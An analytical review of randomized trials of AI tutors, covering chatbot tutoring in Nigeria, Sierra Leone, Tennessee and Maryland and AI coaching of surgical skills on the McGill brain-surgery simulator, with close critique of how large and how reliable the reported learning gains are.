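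The pupils still learned more than they otherwise would have, but we can't use gains expressed in years to estimate how much of an apprenticeship an AI could replace. A tutor that adds a fixed amount of learning saves a lot of time for someone who would otherwise learn slowly, and much less for an apprentice learning quickly beside an expert. For a person without an expert, the most relevant comparison is how fast they would learn from books, videos and their own mistakes, which none of these trials measured.

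### From six weeks to a whole year

The Nigerian researchers also estimated the gain from a full school year of their programme, with two after-school sessions a week. They predicted 2.2 SD with perfect attendance, 1.55 SD with the 72% attendance they had observed, and 1.2 SD with 50%. The highest figure would exceed Bloom's two sigma and, at Evans and Yuan's rates, equal 11 to 15 years of schooling.

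De Simone and colleagues reached 2.2 SD by multiplying an estimated gain of 0.031 SD per session by 72, the number of sessions in a 36-week year with two sessions a week. These figures again refer to the overall score. In English alone, students gained 0.025 SD per session, which would make 1.8 SD over the year.

The multiplication assumes that pupils learn as much in the seventieth session as in the seventh. The lottery can't test this, because it gives only one average gain at one average level of attendance, which a straight line fits as well as any curve. The researchers also compared pupils who came to different numbers of sessions, and saw no sign that gains were levelling off. But pupils chose how often to come, and the programme had only twelve sessions. The table shows three invented learning curves that agree at twelve sessions and then diverge.

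| Shape of the curve | Gain after 6 sessions | After 12 | After 72 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 0.19 SD | 0.37 SD | 2.23 SD |
| Levels off towards 1 SD | 0.21 SD | 0.37 SD | 0.94 SD |
| Levels off towards 0.6 SD | 0.23 SD | 0.37 SD | 0.60 SD |

At six sessions, the curves differ by at most 0.04 SD. The standard error of the trial's main result was 0.07 SD, so the trial could not realistically distinguish the curves.

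Even if every session is equally useful, more sessions need not produce a larger gain in standard deviations. Each session covered a separate topic from the English curriculum, and the test covered the curriculum for those six weeks. Suppose a session raises a pupil's score on that day's topic by 10 percentage points and does nothing for other topics. A pupil who attends all twelve sessions then scores 10 points higher on a test of the twelve topics, so each session appears to add just under a point. A pupil who attends 72 sessions on 72 topics learns six times as much, but also scores 10 points higher on a test of all of them. The gain on the year-long school exam suggests that the sessions also improved pupils' English more generally, so the truth is probably somewhere between this example and the straight line.

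De Simone and colleagues give two reasons for optimism. Pupils spent much of the first few sessions creating accounts and getting used to the chatbot, so they may have learned more in later sessions than in the average one. A chatbot can also adjust as a pupil improves, so it should stay useful for longer than a fixed set of exercises. But the results of the older programmes they cite don't suggest that gains grow in proportion to time. In India, after-school lessons with adaptive software raised scores by 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi over four and a half months. The gain in Hindi is about the same as Nigeria's gain in English but took three times as long. The software and the tests were different, so this is only a rough comparison, but it doesn't support a prediction of 2 SD.

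Google's statement that pupils in Sierra Leone benefited more the more they used Gemini has a similar weakness. Google used the random assignment of classrooms to estimate a benefit of 0.016 SD per hour. That is essentially the overall gain divided by the average time pupils used Gemini, about 15 hours, so the estimate would be the same if the entire gain had come from the first five hours.

### The AI, the extra time and the teachers

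In Nigeria, pupils with a place in the programme got up to 18 more hours of English than pupils without one, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the extra practice. De Simone and colleagues doubt that extra time with teachers explains the result, because human tutoring tends to have little effect outside small groups. They may be right about the teachers, but the pupils also spent those hours reading, writing and answering questions in English, which could have helped them with any decent set of exercises, even without a chatbot. The researchers credit the whole programme, including the teachers and the prompts, and suggest that future trials test its parts separately.

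*Experimental Evidence on Four Policies to Increase Learning at Scale* (2024) reports a trial in Ghana of four policies that did not use AI: remedial lessons with teaching assistants, remedial lessons after school, smaller classes, and grouping pupils by level for part of the day. These raised learning by about 0.1 SD, or 0.4 SD after adjusting for the many schools and teachers that did not carry them out as planned. The adjusted figure is at least as large as the 0.3 SD that De Simone's estimate implies for English after all twelve sessions. Human teaching can therefore produce gains of this size when schools carry it out, and part of a chatbot's advantage may be that it is easier to deliver.

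Sierra Leone provides the best evidence that the AI itself helped, because both groups spent the same number of periods on mathematics and their teachers had the same training. But the classes with Gemini also got tablets or computers and a new lesson structure, and their students worked in pairs. Local staff at every school charged the devices and fixed faults. A comparison group that did the same paired work from printed sheets would have shown how much Gemini contributed, as the German physics studies did for their chatbots. Google describes the teachers' contribution as equally essential.

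Some of the benefit may have come through the teachers. In focus groups after the trial, 13 of them described using Gemini to prepare lessons, and 12 described learning from it, including new ways to explain fractions and ratios. If this improved their teaching in the Gemini classes, pupils benefited from the AI indirectly as well as directly. If the teachers also used what they had learned in their ordinary classes, the trial understated the benefit. Either way, a person studying alone with a chatbot would get only part of what these classes got.

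Rori is the closest of the three to studying alone, since teachers in its sessions only dealt with technical problems. Pupils with Rori spent no longer at school than the others, but they spent their hour of study hall on mathematics, while the others could use it for any subject. The trial therefore does not separate the effect of the tutor from that of extra mathematics practice. Study hall also gave the pupils a fixed time, a phone and an adult in the room, and the AEA RCT Registry entry describes frequent visits to check that schools were using Rori as intended.

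The trial in that entry was designed to test Rori without such close supervision. The planned sample was about 2,500 pupils at 17 schools, including government schools and private schools outside the Rising Academies network, between February and May 2025. The entry gives no results. According to the entry, the trial could reliably detect only effects of 0.49 SD or more, so it could easily miss a gain as large as the original 0.36 SD. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a proposed successor with 45 schools and about 8,100 pupils, and reports only that the pilot showed the programme was feasible. Until one of these trials produces results, the evidence for Rori comes from the original 11 schools.

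## Why have larger trials found smaller or negative effects?

Three recent American trials each tested an AI tutor with more than 2,000 learners. One found a small gain that the AI may not have caused, one found no overall gain a week later, and one found lower grades. These weak results are partly explained by low use of the tutors and by comparison groups that already had decent teaching or practice software. Small trials of any kind of programme also tend to exaggerate gains, for statistical reasons.

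### Two years of Khanmigo

Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the non-profit learning website Khan Academy, asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. According to K-12 Dive, the number of American school pupils using it rose from 40,000 to 700,000 in one year.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khan Academy with Khanmigo for two school years at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. The roughly 2,500 pupils were behind in mathematics and already had daily remedial sessions in small groups. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose which year groups would spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other year groups continued their usual sessions, which at 14 of the schools included practice software without a conversational AI.

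Year groups with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 SD more per school year on a national mathematics test, and 0.08 SD more in the second year alone. A gain of 0.06 SD would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 52nd, but the estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.13 SD.

Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that his organization had no part in designing or running the trial, and that he would anchor on a higher figure of 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of a full year of taking part. Pupils left the remedial sessions once their scores improved, so in the second year they were in the sessions only about 61% of the time, and dividing 0.084 by 0.61 gives 0.14. If pupils kept some benefit after leaving, 0.14 is too high.

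Khan Academy's exercises could account for the whole gain without its AI tutor, Khanmigo. An earlier study of the website, from before it had an AI tutor, estimated that an hour of practice raises scores by 0.0047 SD on average and by 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used it best. Pupils in the second year of the Tennessee trial practised for 10.8 hours on average, which at those rates would produce 0.05 to 0.09 SD. The earlier study did not randomize, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that little of the gain came from Khanmigo.

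A possible reason is that pupils made little use of the tutor. In message logs from 563 pupils, 96% tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil sent it nothing on two-thirds of the days they practised. A tutor should help most when pupils make mistakes, but the typical pupil messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made one. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or any reasoning. Most of the others were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts, and some were off-topic, such as requests for jokes.

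In January 2026 Khan Academy made its tutor, Khanmigo, open automatically, and pupils messaged it no more often than before. The extra click previously needed to open it was therefore probably not the main obstacle to its use.

### Other tutors that pupils ignored

Younger children used an AI reading tutor even less. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two randomized trials with about 350 primary school pupils, who were supposed to do two half-hour sessions a week. Nearly half of those left to use the tutor alone never did, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Encouragement from human helpers added one to four minutes, but reading scores did not improve. Robinson, one of the researchers, told Chalkbeat that use never came close to the amount needed to test whether the tutor works.

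Only about 5% of pupils use a typical program as its makers recommend, which education researchers call the five-percent problem. Better design may increase use a little. Barshay describes Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor that 6,000 pupils in Arizona could talk to aloud in several languages, and which appeared as a cartoon of their own teacher. About half of them solved at least two problems a week, but only 6% used it for half an hour a week. These regular users scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less. But the study did not randomize, and teachers decided which pupils to give problems to, so the regular users may simply have been keener on mathematics.

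AI has done better when human tutors used it. In an American trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, summarized by Walker and colleagues, an AI suggested replies to the tutor during online lessons. Pupils whose tutors had the AI were about four percentage points more likely to master the topic, and the gains were larger for pupils with less experienced tutors. The AI did not have to hold the pupils' attention because the human tutors did.

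### A tutor that stepped in after mistakes

If low use were the whole problem, a tutor that pupils couldn't ignore should do much better. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built such a tutor, NUMI, and tested it in a trial of 6,997 pupils in the same Tennessee county. The trial consisted of just one mathematics lesson of about 50 minutes and a four-question test a week later. All the pupils had the same videos and exercises. After a mistake, half of them saw a worked solution, while the AI led the other half through the problem step by step.

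Pupils did use NUMI. Those who had to get three answers in a row right before moving on went through an average of 2.3 guided explanations each, and 42% typed at least one serious mathematical message. In this group, the AI made the next answer after a mistake 8.5 percentage points more likely to be right, and pupils needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer. But getting there took 2.9 minutes longer because each attempt was slower. The LISP tutor of the 1980s, by contrast, saved students hours of hunting for errors.

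A week later, pupils who had the AI did no better overall. Despite its size, the trial could still have missed a useful effect, because one lesson taught so little. Pupils who had no AI and could move on when they liked answered 39% of questions correctly on the topic they had practised, against 34% on a topic they had not. The 95% interval for the AI's effect on that five-point gain runs from a reduction of about four points to an increase of nearly three, so the AI could have removed most of the lesson's benefit or increased it by half.

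The most encouraging result came from pupils who had to get three answers right in a row. On one of the questions they had practised for, 40.2% of those with the AI answered correctly, against 37.0% of those without it, a difference of about 0.06 SD. Walker and colleagues call this a significant gain, but its p-value was 0.065, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The website was slow early in the week, which held back the AI group most, so a faster version might do somewhat better.

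A run of successes can mislead people about their own readiness. Among pupils without the AI, the three-in-a-row rule led to nearly five more practice questions and raised the share who got three in a row by 29 percentage points, but it did not raise their scores a week later.

### Lower grades at Maryland

The University of Maryland built an AI study assistant on GPT-4o that answered questions using materials chosen by each instructor. According to Barshay, the provost wanted to test it before offering it to all 40,000 students. In autumn 2025, the trial covered 30 instructors and 2,379 of their students. Half of the instructors, chosen at random, added the assistant to their courses, and the rest taught without it.

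Liu, Sweet and colleagues report in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that students with access to the tutor got final grades 0.37 SD lower than students in other sections of the same course. Across all the courses, including some that the researchers could match only with a similar course, the gap was 0.29 SD and only weakly significant (p < 0.10). Homework scores did not improve either. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

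Liu and colleagues suspect that the assistant displaced other study. Recorded participation in online coursework, such as quizzes, discussions and assignments, was 0.90 SD lower in courses that had the assistant. Students who used it were also more likely to report asking their instructors fewer questions. About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

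The size of the loss is doubtful because the trial randomized only 30 instructors, who differ in how strictly they grade and in how many quizzes and discussions they set. Suppose, for illustration, that the SD of instructors' average grades was 0.4 times the SD of student grades. Two random groups of 15 instructors would then differ by 0.15 SD or more about a third of the time, even if the assistant had no effect. Comparing sections of the same course removes differences between courses but not between instructors. The drop in participation is doubtful for the same reason, and at 0.90 SD it is so large that differences in how instructors ran their courses may well explain part of it.

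Giving all students the same exam, marked by people who did not know who had the assistant, would have been more convincing than using grades. The trial is good evidence that access to the assistant did not produce a large gain, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning*, a smaller trial of the same kind of tutor, found no significant difference in performance, interest or confidence in an introductory marketing course. In *Let's Chat*, Meyer, Page and colleagues studied an older, simpler kind of chatbot that sent messages to students in large university courses. It raised final grades and increased students' use of support such as tutoring. A chatbot that directs students back to their coursework may be less likely to harm learning than one that lets them avoid it.

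### Why small trials look better

The trials in Tennessee and Maryland fit the wider evidence reasonably well. Of the 52 causal studies in the Stanford review by Walker and colleagues, 42 tested tools for students. The reviewers concluded that AI seems to help more when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use consistently improves learning. Some large trials found gains. In a trial with about 19,000 pupils in Brazil, AI feedback on writing improved essay scores, and adding human graders did not improve them further.

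Effects are generally smaller in larger education trials, as Evans and Yuan found in poorer countries. One reason is that a research team can look after five classrooms more closely than five hundred. Another is selective publication. A small trial can reach statistical significance only if its estimate is large, so if researchers or companies mainly publish significant gains, the published small trials will exaggerate the effect. The table shows by how much for a tutor that truly raises scores by 0.1 SD, with learners assigned individually to two equal groups.

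| Learners in the trial | Smallest significant gain | Chance of finding a significant gain | Average gain among trials that find one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.55 SD | 5% | 0.67 SD |
| 200 | 0.28 SD | 11% | 0.35 SD |
| 1,000 | 0.12 SD | 35% | 0.17 SD |
| 7,000 | 0.05 SD | 99% | 0.10 SD |

Nobody knows how strong this selection is for AI tutors, and the Stanford review does not estimate it. The review includes many small studies that found nothing, such as the Cologne study that compared a chatbot with Excel, so researchers clearly publish some disappointing results. Most of the papers in its database are preprints, which authors can post without persuading a journal that the result is interesting. But a company that tests its own tutor and finds no benefit has little reason to tell anyone, and a review can't include unreported trials. Selection probably accounts for some of the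 difference between small and large trials, though it can't explain why pupils ignored Khanmigo.

Developer involvement explains less than one might expect. Developers were involved in the British, Harvard, Sierra Leone and Ghana trials, which all reported good results. But Oreopoulos and colleagues also built NUMI themselves, and Maryland's provost co-wrote the paper on the university's own assistant. Developers may take more care that people use a tutor properly, which would make their results real but hard to repeat elsewhere.

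The comparison group matters more. The gain in Nigeria included the benefit of extra lessons. NUMI's comparison group had everything except the AI, and most of Khanmigo's had other software or a teacher. Small studies with demanding comparisons have also found little. Walker and colleagues summarize one in which 124 people, all of whom had studied biology, learned about cell division. Those using an AI that combined text and pictures did better than those using a text-only AI, but no better than those who searched a textbook. In another, 344 English pupils understood and remembered a passage better if they took notes than if they only discussed it with a chatbot. The Harvard tutor is an exception, since students learned more with it than in a good class.

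Tests that closely match the lesson help explain the rest of the difference. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) found a gain of 0.33 SD from Medly, an AI tutor for science exams in England. Pupils did one half-hour activity a week for four weeks, then took a five-question test on the same topic. The comparison was fair, because the other pupils spent the same time revising that topic in their own way. But 28% of the Medly group and 33% of the comparison group missed the final test. It is also much easier to produce a gain on one topic, such as electrolysis, than in science as a whole.

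An AI tutor's measured effect can differ even between two broad tests. In a non-randomized American study of 2,771 pupils, included in the Stanford review, those who used an AI reading tutor scored higher on the state's reading test but not significantly higher on the national test that schools also gave. Khanmigo's gain was also measured on a national test, but Khan Academy used pupils' earlier scores on that test to choose their exercises. Tennessee's state test has no such link, so its results will be a useful check.

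Harrison and colleagues point out that AI tutors change faster than researchers can finish large trials, so the published results describe old versions and may understate what current tutors can do. The Maryland assistant ran on a 2024 model, and current models are far more capable. But some of the Khanmigo pupils never asked a question, so better answers would not have helped them.

### Would a motivated adult do better?

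The pupils in Tennessee had not chosen to use Khanmigo or to take remedial mathematics. Khan told Chalkbeat that the results highlight how much motivation matters. An adult who has decided to learn a skill and has nobody else to ask will probably consult an AI coach much more often than those pupils did.

Pupils in the Khanmigo trial consulted the tutor after 17% of their mistakes, so the trial can't rule out a worthwhile benefit for people who use such a tutor fully. In its second year, the programme raised scores by about 0.03 SD more than the average return to Khan Academy practice would predict. If the tutor caused all of that extra gain, and its benefit grew in proportion to its use, a pupil who consulted it after every mistake would gain about 0.2 SD from the tutor alone. Either assumption could be wrong, and the tutor may have contributed nothing. Pupils used NUMI far more, and its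 effect was still small, which is another reason for caution.

Some direct evidence suggests that AI need not displace other study when learners care about the result. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students study for an exam that rewarded good results. Students with an AI tutor scored 0.23 SD higher than those with only the textbook, and did not put less effort into reading. Those who could use the tutor from the start did better than those who had to read alone first. However, the students studied for only 25 minutes.

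However, people can want a good result without wanting to learn. Maryland's students presumably wanted good grades. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's trial wanted to finish their tasks, and half of those who had AI relied on it to do the work. Someone who wants to be able to work alone has more reason to ask for feedback than for answers.

Motivated learners also need a curriculum. Khan Academy chose each pupil's exercises based on their test scores, and Maryland's instructors chose what their assistant could draw on. Someone teaching themselves has to decide what to practise next, or trust the AI to decide, and keen students differ in how well they manage this. In a three-day study by Anand and Idan, summarized by Walker and colleagues, 179 American undergraduates, mostly engineers, learned about machine learning with or without ChatGPT. Access to ChatGPT raised their scores, but students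 who were better at asking questions and checking the answers gained the most.

Motivation also does not improve poor feedback. Khan Academy and NUMI could mark answers reliably because a computer can check school mathematics. In many practical skills, the coach has to judge from a description or a photograph. If it wrongly approves a faulty step, a more motivated learner will practise the mistake more often.

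## Can an AI tutor teach skills of the hand?

An AI coach can use sensors to measure what the learner's hands are doing, rather than rely on a description or a photograph. The best-tested coaches of this kind come from a laboratory at McGill University in Montreal, where medical students learned to remove a simulated brain tumour. In the three trials of surgical tutoring that compared experts' ratings, students taught by AI did about as well as students taught by people. But the McGill students practised for only about half an hour, and none of the trials tested whether anyone could operate on a patient.

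### How the McGill tutors work

The students used a virtual-reality simulator called NeuroVR. They saw a three-dimensional brain and held two handles that pushed back as tissue would. One handle controlled an aspirator, which sucks out tumour, and the other controlled forceps that can seal a bleeding vessel. Their goal was to remove the whole tumour with little bleeding or damage to the healthy brain around it.

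The laboratory has built two tutors on this simulator. The older one, the Virtual Operative Assistant, gives feedback after each attempt. It compares the student with experts on four measures: bleeding, the force on the forceps, how sharply the forceps accelerate, and the distance between the two instrument tips. Students must reach expert level on bleeding and force before the tutor moves on to the other two.

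The newer tutor gives spoken corrections during the operation. According to Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance*, the laboratory trained it on recordings of neurosurgeons and medical students. Five times a second, it estimates how an expert would handle the instruments at that point. If the student differs from this by more than one standard deviation for at least a second, it plays a correction. It also scores the whole attempt from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert).

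The newer tutor can play only six sentences, such as "Keeping your instruments closer together will improve your performance." If a student makes several errors at once, it plays the sentence for the most serious one, and damage to healthy brain tissue ranks as the most serious of all. Like the older tutor, it isn't a chatbot, and it can't explain a correction, answer a question or suggest a plan for the operation.

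The simulator gives its tutor an advantage by recording force and position 50 times a second and tracking exactly how much virtual blood the patient has lost. A tutor that works through text gets this information only if the student can report it, and a novice usually can't tell whether they are pressing too hard.

Photographs may not be enough either. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Rate Wetlab Suturing Repeatably*, Mushtaq, Alsafi and Brady (2026) used photographs of wounds in pig tissue that five trainee eye surgeons had stitched before and after a course. General-purpose language models scored the photographs consistently but failed to detect the improvement. The sample is tiny, but the result makes sense, because a photograph of a finished wound shows little of how someone made the stitches.

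### Better than an instructor, by one measure

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022) tested the older tutor with 70 medical students with no surgical experience, randomly assigned to the AI, a human instructor or no feedback. Everyone made five attempts of five minutes each, with five-minute breaks for feedback, and then did a longer and more realistic operation. Because of the pandemic, the instructors watched the students' screens remotely, and they chose their advice from a prepared list. The instructors were senior trainees in neurosurgery, as in the later McGill trials, so the word "expert" overstates their experience.

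The laboratory's newer system scored the attempts. On this measure, only the students with the AI tutor improved, from −0.57 to 0.14. Students with an instructor went from −0.60 to −0.62, and those without feedback went from −0.53 to −0.56.

Human experts rated the AI and instructor groups much closer together than the machine's score did. They watched recordings of the realistic operation without knowing who had taught each student, and rated them on a seven-point scale. The averages were 4.63 for the AI group, 4.40 for the instructor group and 3.86 for students without feedback. The AI group's lead over the instructor group was 0.23 points, or roughly 0.2 SD (95% interval from 0.59 points worse to 1.06 points better), compared with more than 2 SD on the machine's score for the same operation. The experts also rated the instructor group significantly better at handling instruments than the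 group without feedback.

Each measure was biased toward a different kind of teaching, as often happens when a test matches the lesson. Four of the 16 measurements behind the machine's score were things the AI had taught, and all six categories in the experts' ratings were things the instructors had taught.

The speed of the AI group's improvement is another reason to distrust the machine's score. Senior experts score above 0.33, so the AI group covered almost four-fifths of the distance from their starting level to that of a senior expert in 25 minutes of practice. Nobody could gain that much of a neurosurgeon's skill so quickly, even in one technique, so the score must leave out much of what experts can do, such as planning the order in which to remove a tumour.

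### Side effects

A tutor that corrects four measures can also change others. Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023), in *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, went back to the recordings of the AI group and the group without feedback, and compared them with recordings of 14 neurosurgeons on 180 measures. Fifty-two measures that the AI had not taught changed significantly in its students but not in the other group. The researchers did not correct for making so many comparisons, but only about nine of 180 measures would appear to change by chance, so most of the 52 changes are probably real, although many of the measures overlap.

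As they practised, the AI's students did less damage to healthy brain tissue and ended within the neurosurgeons' range, while students without feedback did more. But the AI's students also moved their dominant hand more slowly than the neurosurgeons did, and they removed tumour more slowly than the students without feedback. The gap in removal speed was about a third of the neurosurgeons' average speed.

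The likely reason is that all four taught measures assess caution or control and none assesses tumour removal, so a student can score well on all of them by working slowly. A human instructor would probably notice the remaining tumour. Caution and control may be the right priority for a beginner in brain surgery, and the experts still rated these students' movements as more economical than those of students without feedback. But in a task where speed matters, such a tutor could make students less competent while their scores improved.

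### Live coaching, and what remains without it

The older tutor spoke only between attempts, so its students always operated without help. The newer one coaches during the attempt, so students' performance with its help must be separated from their performance without it.

*Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024) compared the newer tutor with instructors who stood beside the student. This was a fairer test than the one in 2022, because the instructors could explain the procedure, suggest a strategy and demonstrate on the simulator. The AI group heard corrections and, after each attempt, watched ten-second clips of their own errors. After each attempt, a third group saw only how their measurements compared with experts'. The analysis covered 97 students, about 32 in each group.

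On the fifth attempt, while still being coached, the AI group scored 0.33 higher than the instructor group. Then everyone did the realistic operation without coaching. The AI group averaged −0.23, the instructor group −0.26 and the third group −0.34, and the differences were not significant. By a rough calculation, the AI group's lead over the instructor group was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.17.

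The AI's advantage therefore nearly vanished when it stopped giving spoken corrections. We can't be sure that this was the cause, because the task also changed from a simple tumour to a complicated one, and skill on the first may not carry over to the second. Yilmaz and colleagues think a larger trial or more practice on the harder task might have revealed a difference. But the simplest explanation is that part of the fifth score came from students following corrections as they heard them.

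Software that guides ultrasound scanning raises the same question. It judges the picture on the screen and gives the user instructions for moving the probe, so a nurse who has never scanned anyone might get a usable picture without learning to scan. Ultrasound suits this approach unusually well because, unlike a carpenter's chisel, an ultrasound machine already displays what the software has to judge.

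The experts again rated the AI group slightly higher than the instructor group on the realistic operation (4.30 against 4.11), but the difference was not significant. The AI group scored significantly higher than the group that saw only its measurements (3.47). These ratings are weak evidence because the two experts barely agreed. The correlation between their scores was 0.26, and they gave identical scores about as often as they would have by chance.

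The correlation between the machine's score and the experts' ratings was only 0.22, which means that one explains about 5% of the variation in the other. This is weak support for Yilmaz and colleagues' suggestion that the two could be used interchangeably. They warn, more convincingly, that neither measure checks the result of the operation, since a student can hold the instruments correctly and still leave much of the tumour behind.

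The trial also gives the best evidence that sensors matter. From the second attempt onwards, students with human instructors pressed harder with the forceps than they had at the start, and by the third their risk of injuring healthy tissue had risen. The instructors couldn't feel the force and had no display of it, so even with good judgement they couldn't correct the error. They may also have been watching the student's other hand.

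### An instructor with the AI's measurements

Giving instructors the AI's measurements should help if they can add the judgement it lacks. Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 88 students, and analysed results from 87, in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*. One group heard the AI's spoken corrections. In the second, coloured lights showed an instructor when the AI had detected an error, and the instructor read the AI's correction aloud word for word. In the third, an instructor saw the same lights but could respond in their own words.

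The design separates the effect of a human voice from that of human judgement. On the fifth attempt, with coaching on, students whose instructor read out the AI's sentences scored 0.23 higher than students who heard them from the machine. Perhaps people listen more carefully to someone standing next to them. In the realistic operation, without coaching, that advantage almost disappeared (−0.32 against −0.35). The group whose instructor spoke freely scored −0.14, which was 0.20 higher than the group with the AI alone (95% interval 0.06 to 0.34), or about 0.7 SD.

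The table shows how far students with the AI tutor were ahead of students with human instructors on the machine's score in each trial. Negative figures mean the AI's students were behind.

| Trial | Human instruction | End of coached practice | Realistic operation, no coaching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fazlollahi and colleagues | Remote, from a prepared list | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Yilmaz and colleagues | In person | 0.33 | 0.03 (not significant) |
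| Giglio and colleagues | In person, reading the AI's sentences | −0.23 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Giglio and colleagues | In person, with the AI's error signals and their own words | −0.26 | −0.20 |

The AI did best against the weakest form of human teaching, and it fell behind once instructors had its measurements.

The last result is encouraging for human teachers, but one neurosurgery trainee gave all the free-form lessons. That person may have been an unusually good teacher, and results from 28 students can't show whether other instructors would do as well. The trial also had no group whose instructor lacked the AI's signals, so it doesn't show how much the signals added.

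On a sixth practice attempt, however, the groups' overall scores did not differ significantly. Students repeated the same task without coaching, which makes this the cleanest test of learning in any of these trials. Giglio and colleagues suggest that students were tired, but that doesn't explain why the difference returned in the next operation, which was longer and harder. With groups this small, the inconsistency may be due to chance. The free-form instructor's students still caused less risk of bleeding and injury than the AI's students on the sixth attempt, so they had probably learned something extra.

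The students with the free-form instructor also seem to have learned quickly. Davidovic and colleagues found that they needed about a third fewer corrections on the third attempt than on the second, though they reported more mental effort and frustration than the AI's students. Davidovic and colleagues also cite an earlier McGill trial in which students improved when they had a human instructor first and the AI afterwards. Perhaps short corrections make more sense once an instructor has explained what the operation is for.

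Combining an AI tutor with an instructor gives up the main benefit of the AI, which is saving instructors' time. In the 2022 trial, the AI saved about 53 hours of that time, or a little over two hours per student, but an instructor who responds to the AI's signals has to be there throughout. Students didn't seem to want to learn from the AI alone anyway, since 22 of the 23 it taught in that trial said they would prefer to learn from both.

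### Two reviews of the same few trials

The fourth trial, by Sun and Liu, was larger and came from outside McGill. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* (Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it randomly assigned 124 third-year medical students to a different AI system, a human tutor or self-study. Experts' ratings averaged 3.90 for students taught by the AI and 4.20 for those taught by the human tutor, and the difference was not significant. With 41 students in each of these groups, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 SD or more, so it doesn't show that the two kinds of teaching were equally good.

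The two reviews published in 2026 had few trials to pool, which limits the precision of their results. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* reports a small advantage for AI of 0.20 points in experts' ratings, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.39. About 80% of the weight in that estimate comes from one Taiwanese study of stitching and tying knots, and the gain is no longer statistically significant if any one of the three studies is left out.

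The Taiwanese study is a poor basis for comparing AI tutors with experts. Yang and Shulruf (2019), in *An expert-led and artificial intelligence system-assisted tutoring course*, let junior doctors choose between ordinary training, extra lessons with an expert, and extra lessons with both an expert and an AI system. The most motivated doctors may have chosen the most teaching. The study also supplies most of the evidence that AI tutors teach better than experts, even though it tested the AI only alongside an expert.

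The reviews did not find a significant difference on the machine's score either. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* found a pooled advantage of 0.25 for AI, but it fell to zero without the 2022 McGill trial. Shah and colleagues left out the trial by Yilmaz and counted the instructors who read out the AI's sentences in Giglio's trial as ordinary human tutors. That comparison tests the effect of who speaks the words, and gives little evidence about whether a person or a machine is better at choosing what to say.

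The reviews found opposite effects on mental load. In the first, AI tutoring added 0.23 points on a five-point scale to the effort students spent on understanding the teaching, as opposed to doing the task. Shah and colleagues found that overall mental load was 0.17 points lower with AI. The first result depends on Yilmaz's trial, where the typical ratings were 1.19 with the AI and 1.13 with an instructor. A difference that small would hardly matter to a student, even if it is real. These trials don't show that short spoken corrections during a delicate movement are a serious problem, though they may well be distracting.

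### From a simulator to real work

Each of the three McGill trials took place in a single session, which lasted about 90 minutes in the two later ones. Students weren't tested again, so the trials don't show how much students retained or whether those taught by the AI would have kept improving. In the 2022 trial, the AI group's scores levelled off after the third round of feedback. In the two later trials, every group's average score in the realistic operation was still below zero, on the novice side of the scale. None of the trials set a standard for working alone and counted how many students met it.

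The students were also volunteers at the very start of their training, when almost any good advice helps. The systems might help advanced trainees less, since their remaining errors are more likely to be in judgement than in force or distance. But an AI tutor might help more over months than it did in half an hour because, unlike a senior surgeon, it can supervise every practice session.

Some evidence comes from real operations. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* describes a trial in China in which 18 novice surgeons each removed several gallbladders under supervision. After the operations, some had half-hour coaching sessions based on an AI's report on the video, while the others studied on their own. The coached surgeons improved more in performance and safety. Their extra improvement may have come more from the coaching than from the AI, but the trial shows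 that this kind of feedback doesn't require a virtual patient.

The same review includes a Chilean study suggesting that practice on a simulator can save a lot of time, even without an AI tutor. First-year surgical trainees did 16 practice sessions on cow intestine, then performed a difficult step of keyhole surgery in the operating room better than qualified general surgeons who had never trained on a simulator. For this one procedure, the sessions seem to have been worth more than years of general experience. But the study compared existing groups of surgeons, and only on a procedure for which one group had prepared intensively. A general surgeon can do many other operations that the trainees could not.

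Some manual skills may not need a coach. In a German trial with 150 medical and dental students, also in that review, novices learned basic stitching from a tutor or from one of two video courses. Based on the number of stitches completed, the researchers concluded that novices could reach an adequate level without feedback. Learners can see whether a stitch holds, but students in the McGill trials who practised without feedback did not improve on the machine's score, probably because it depends on things like force that they could not judge.

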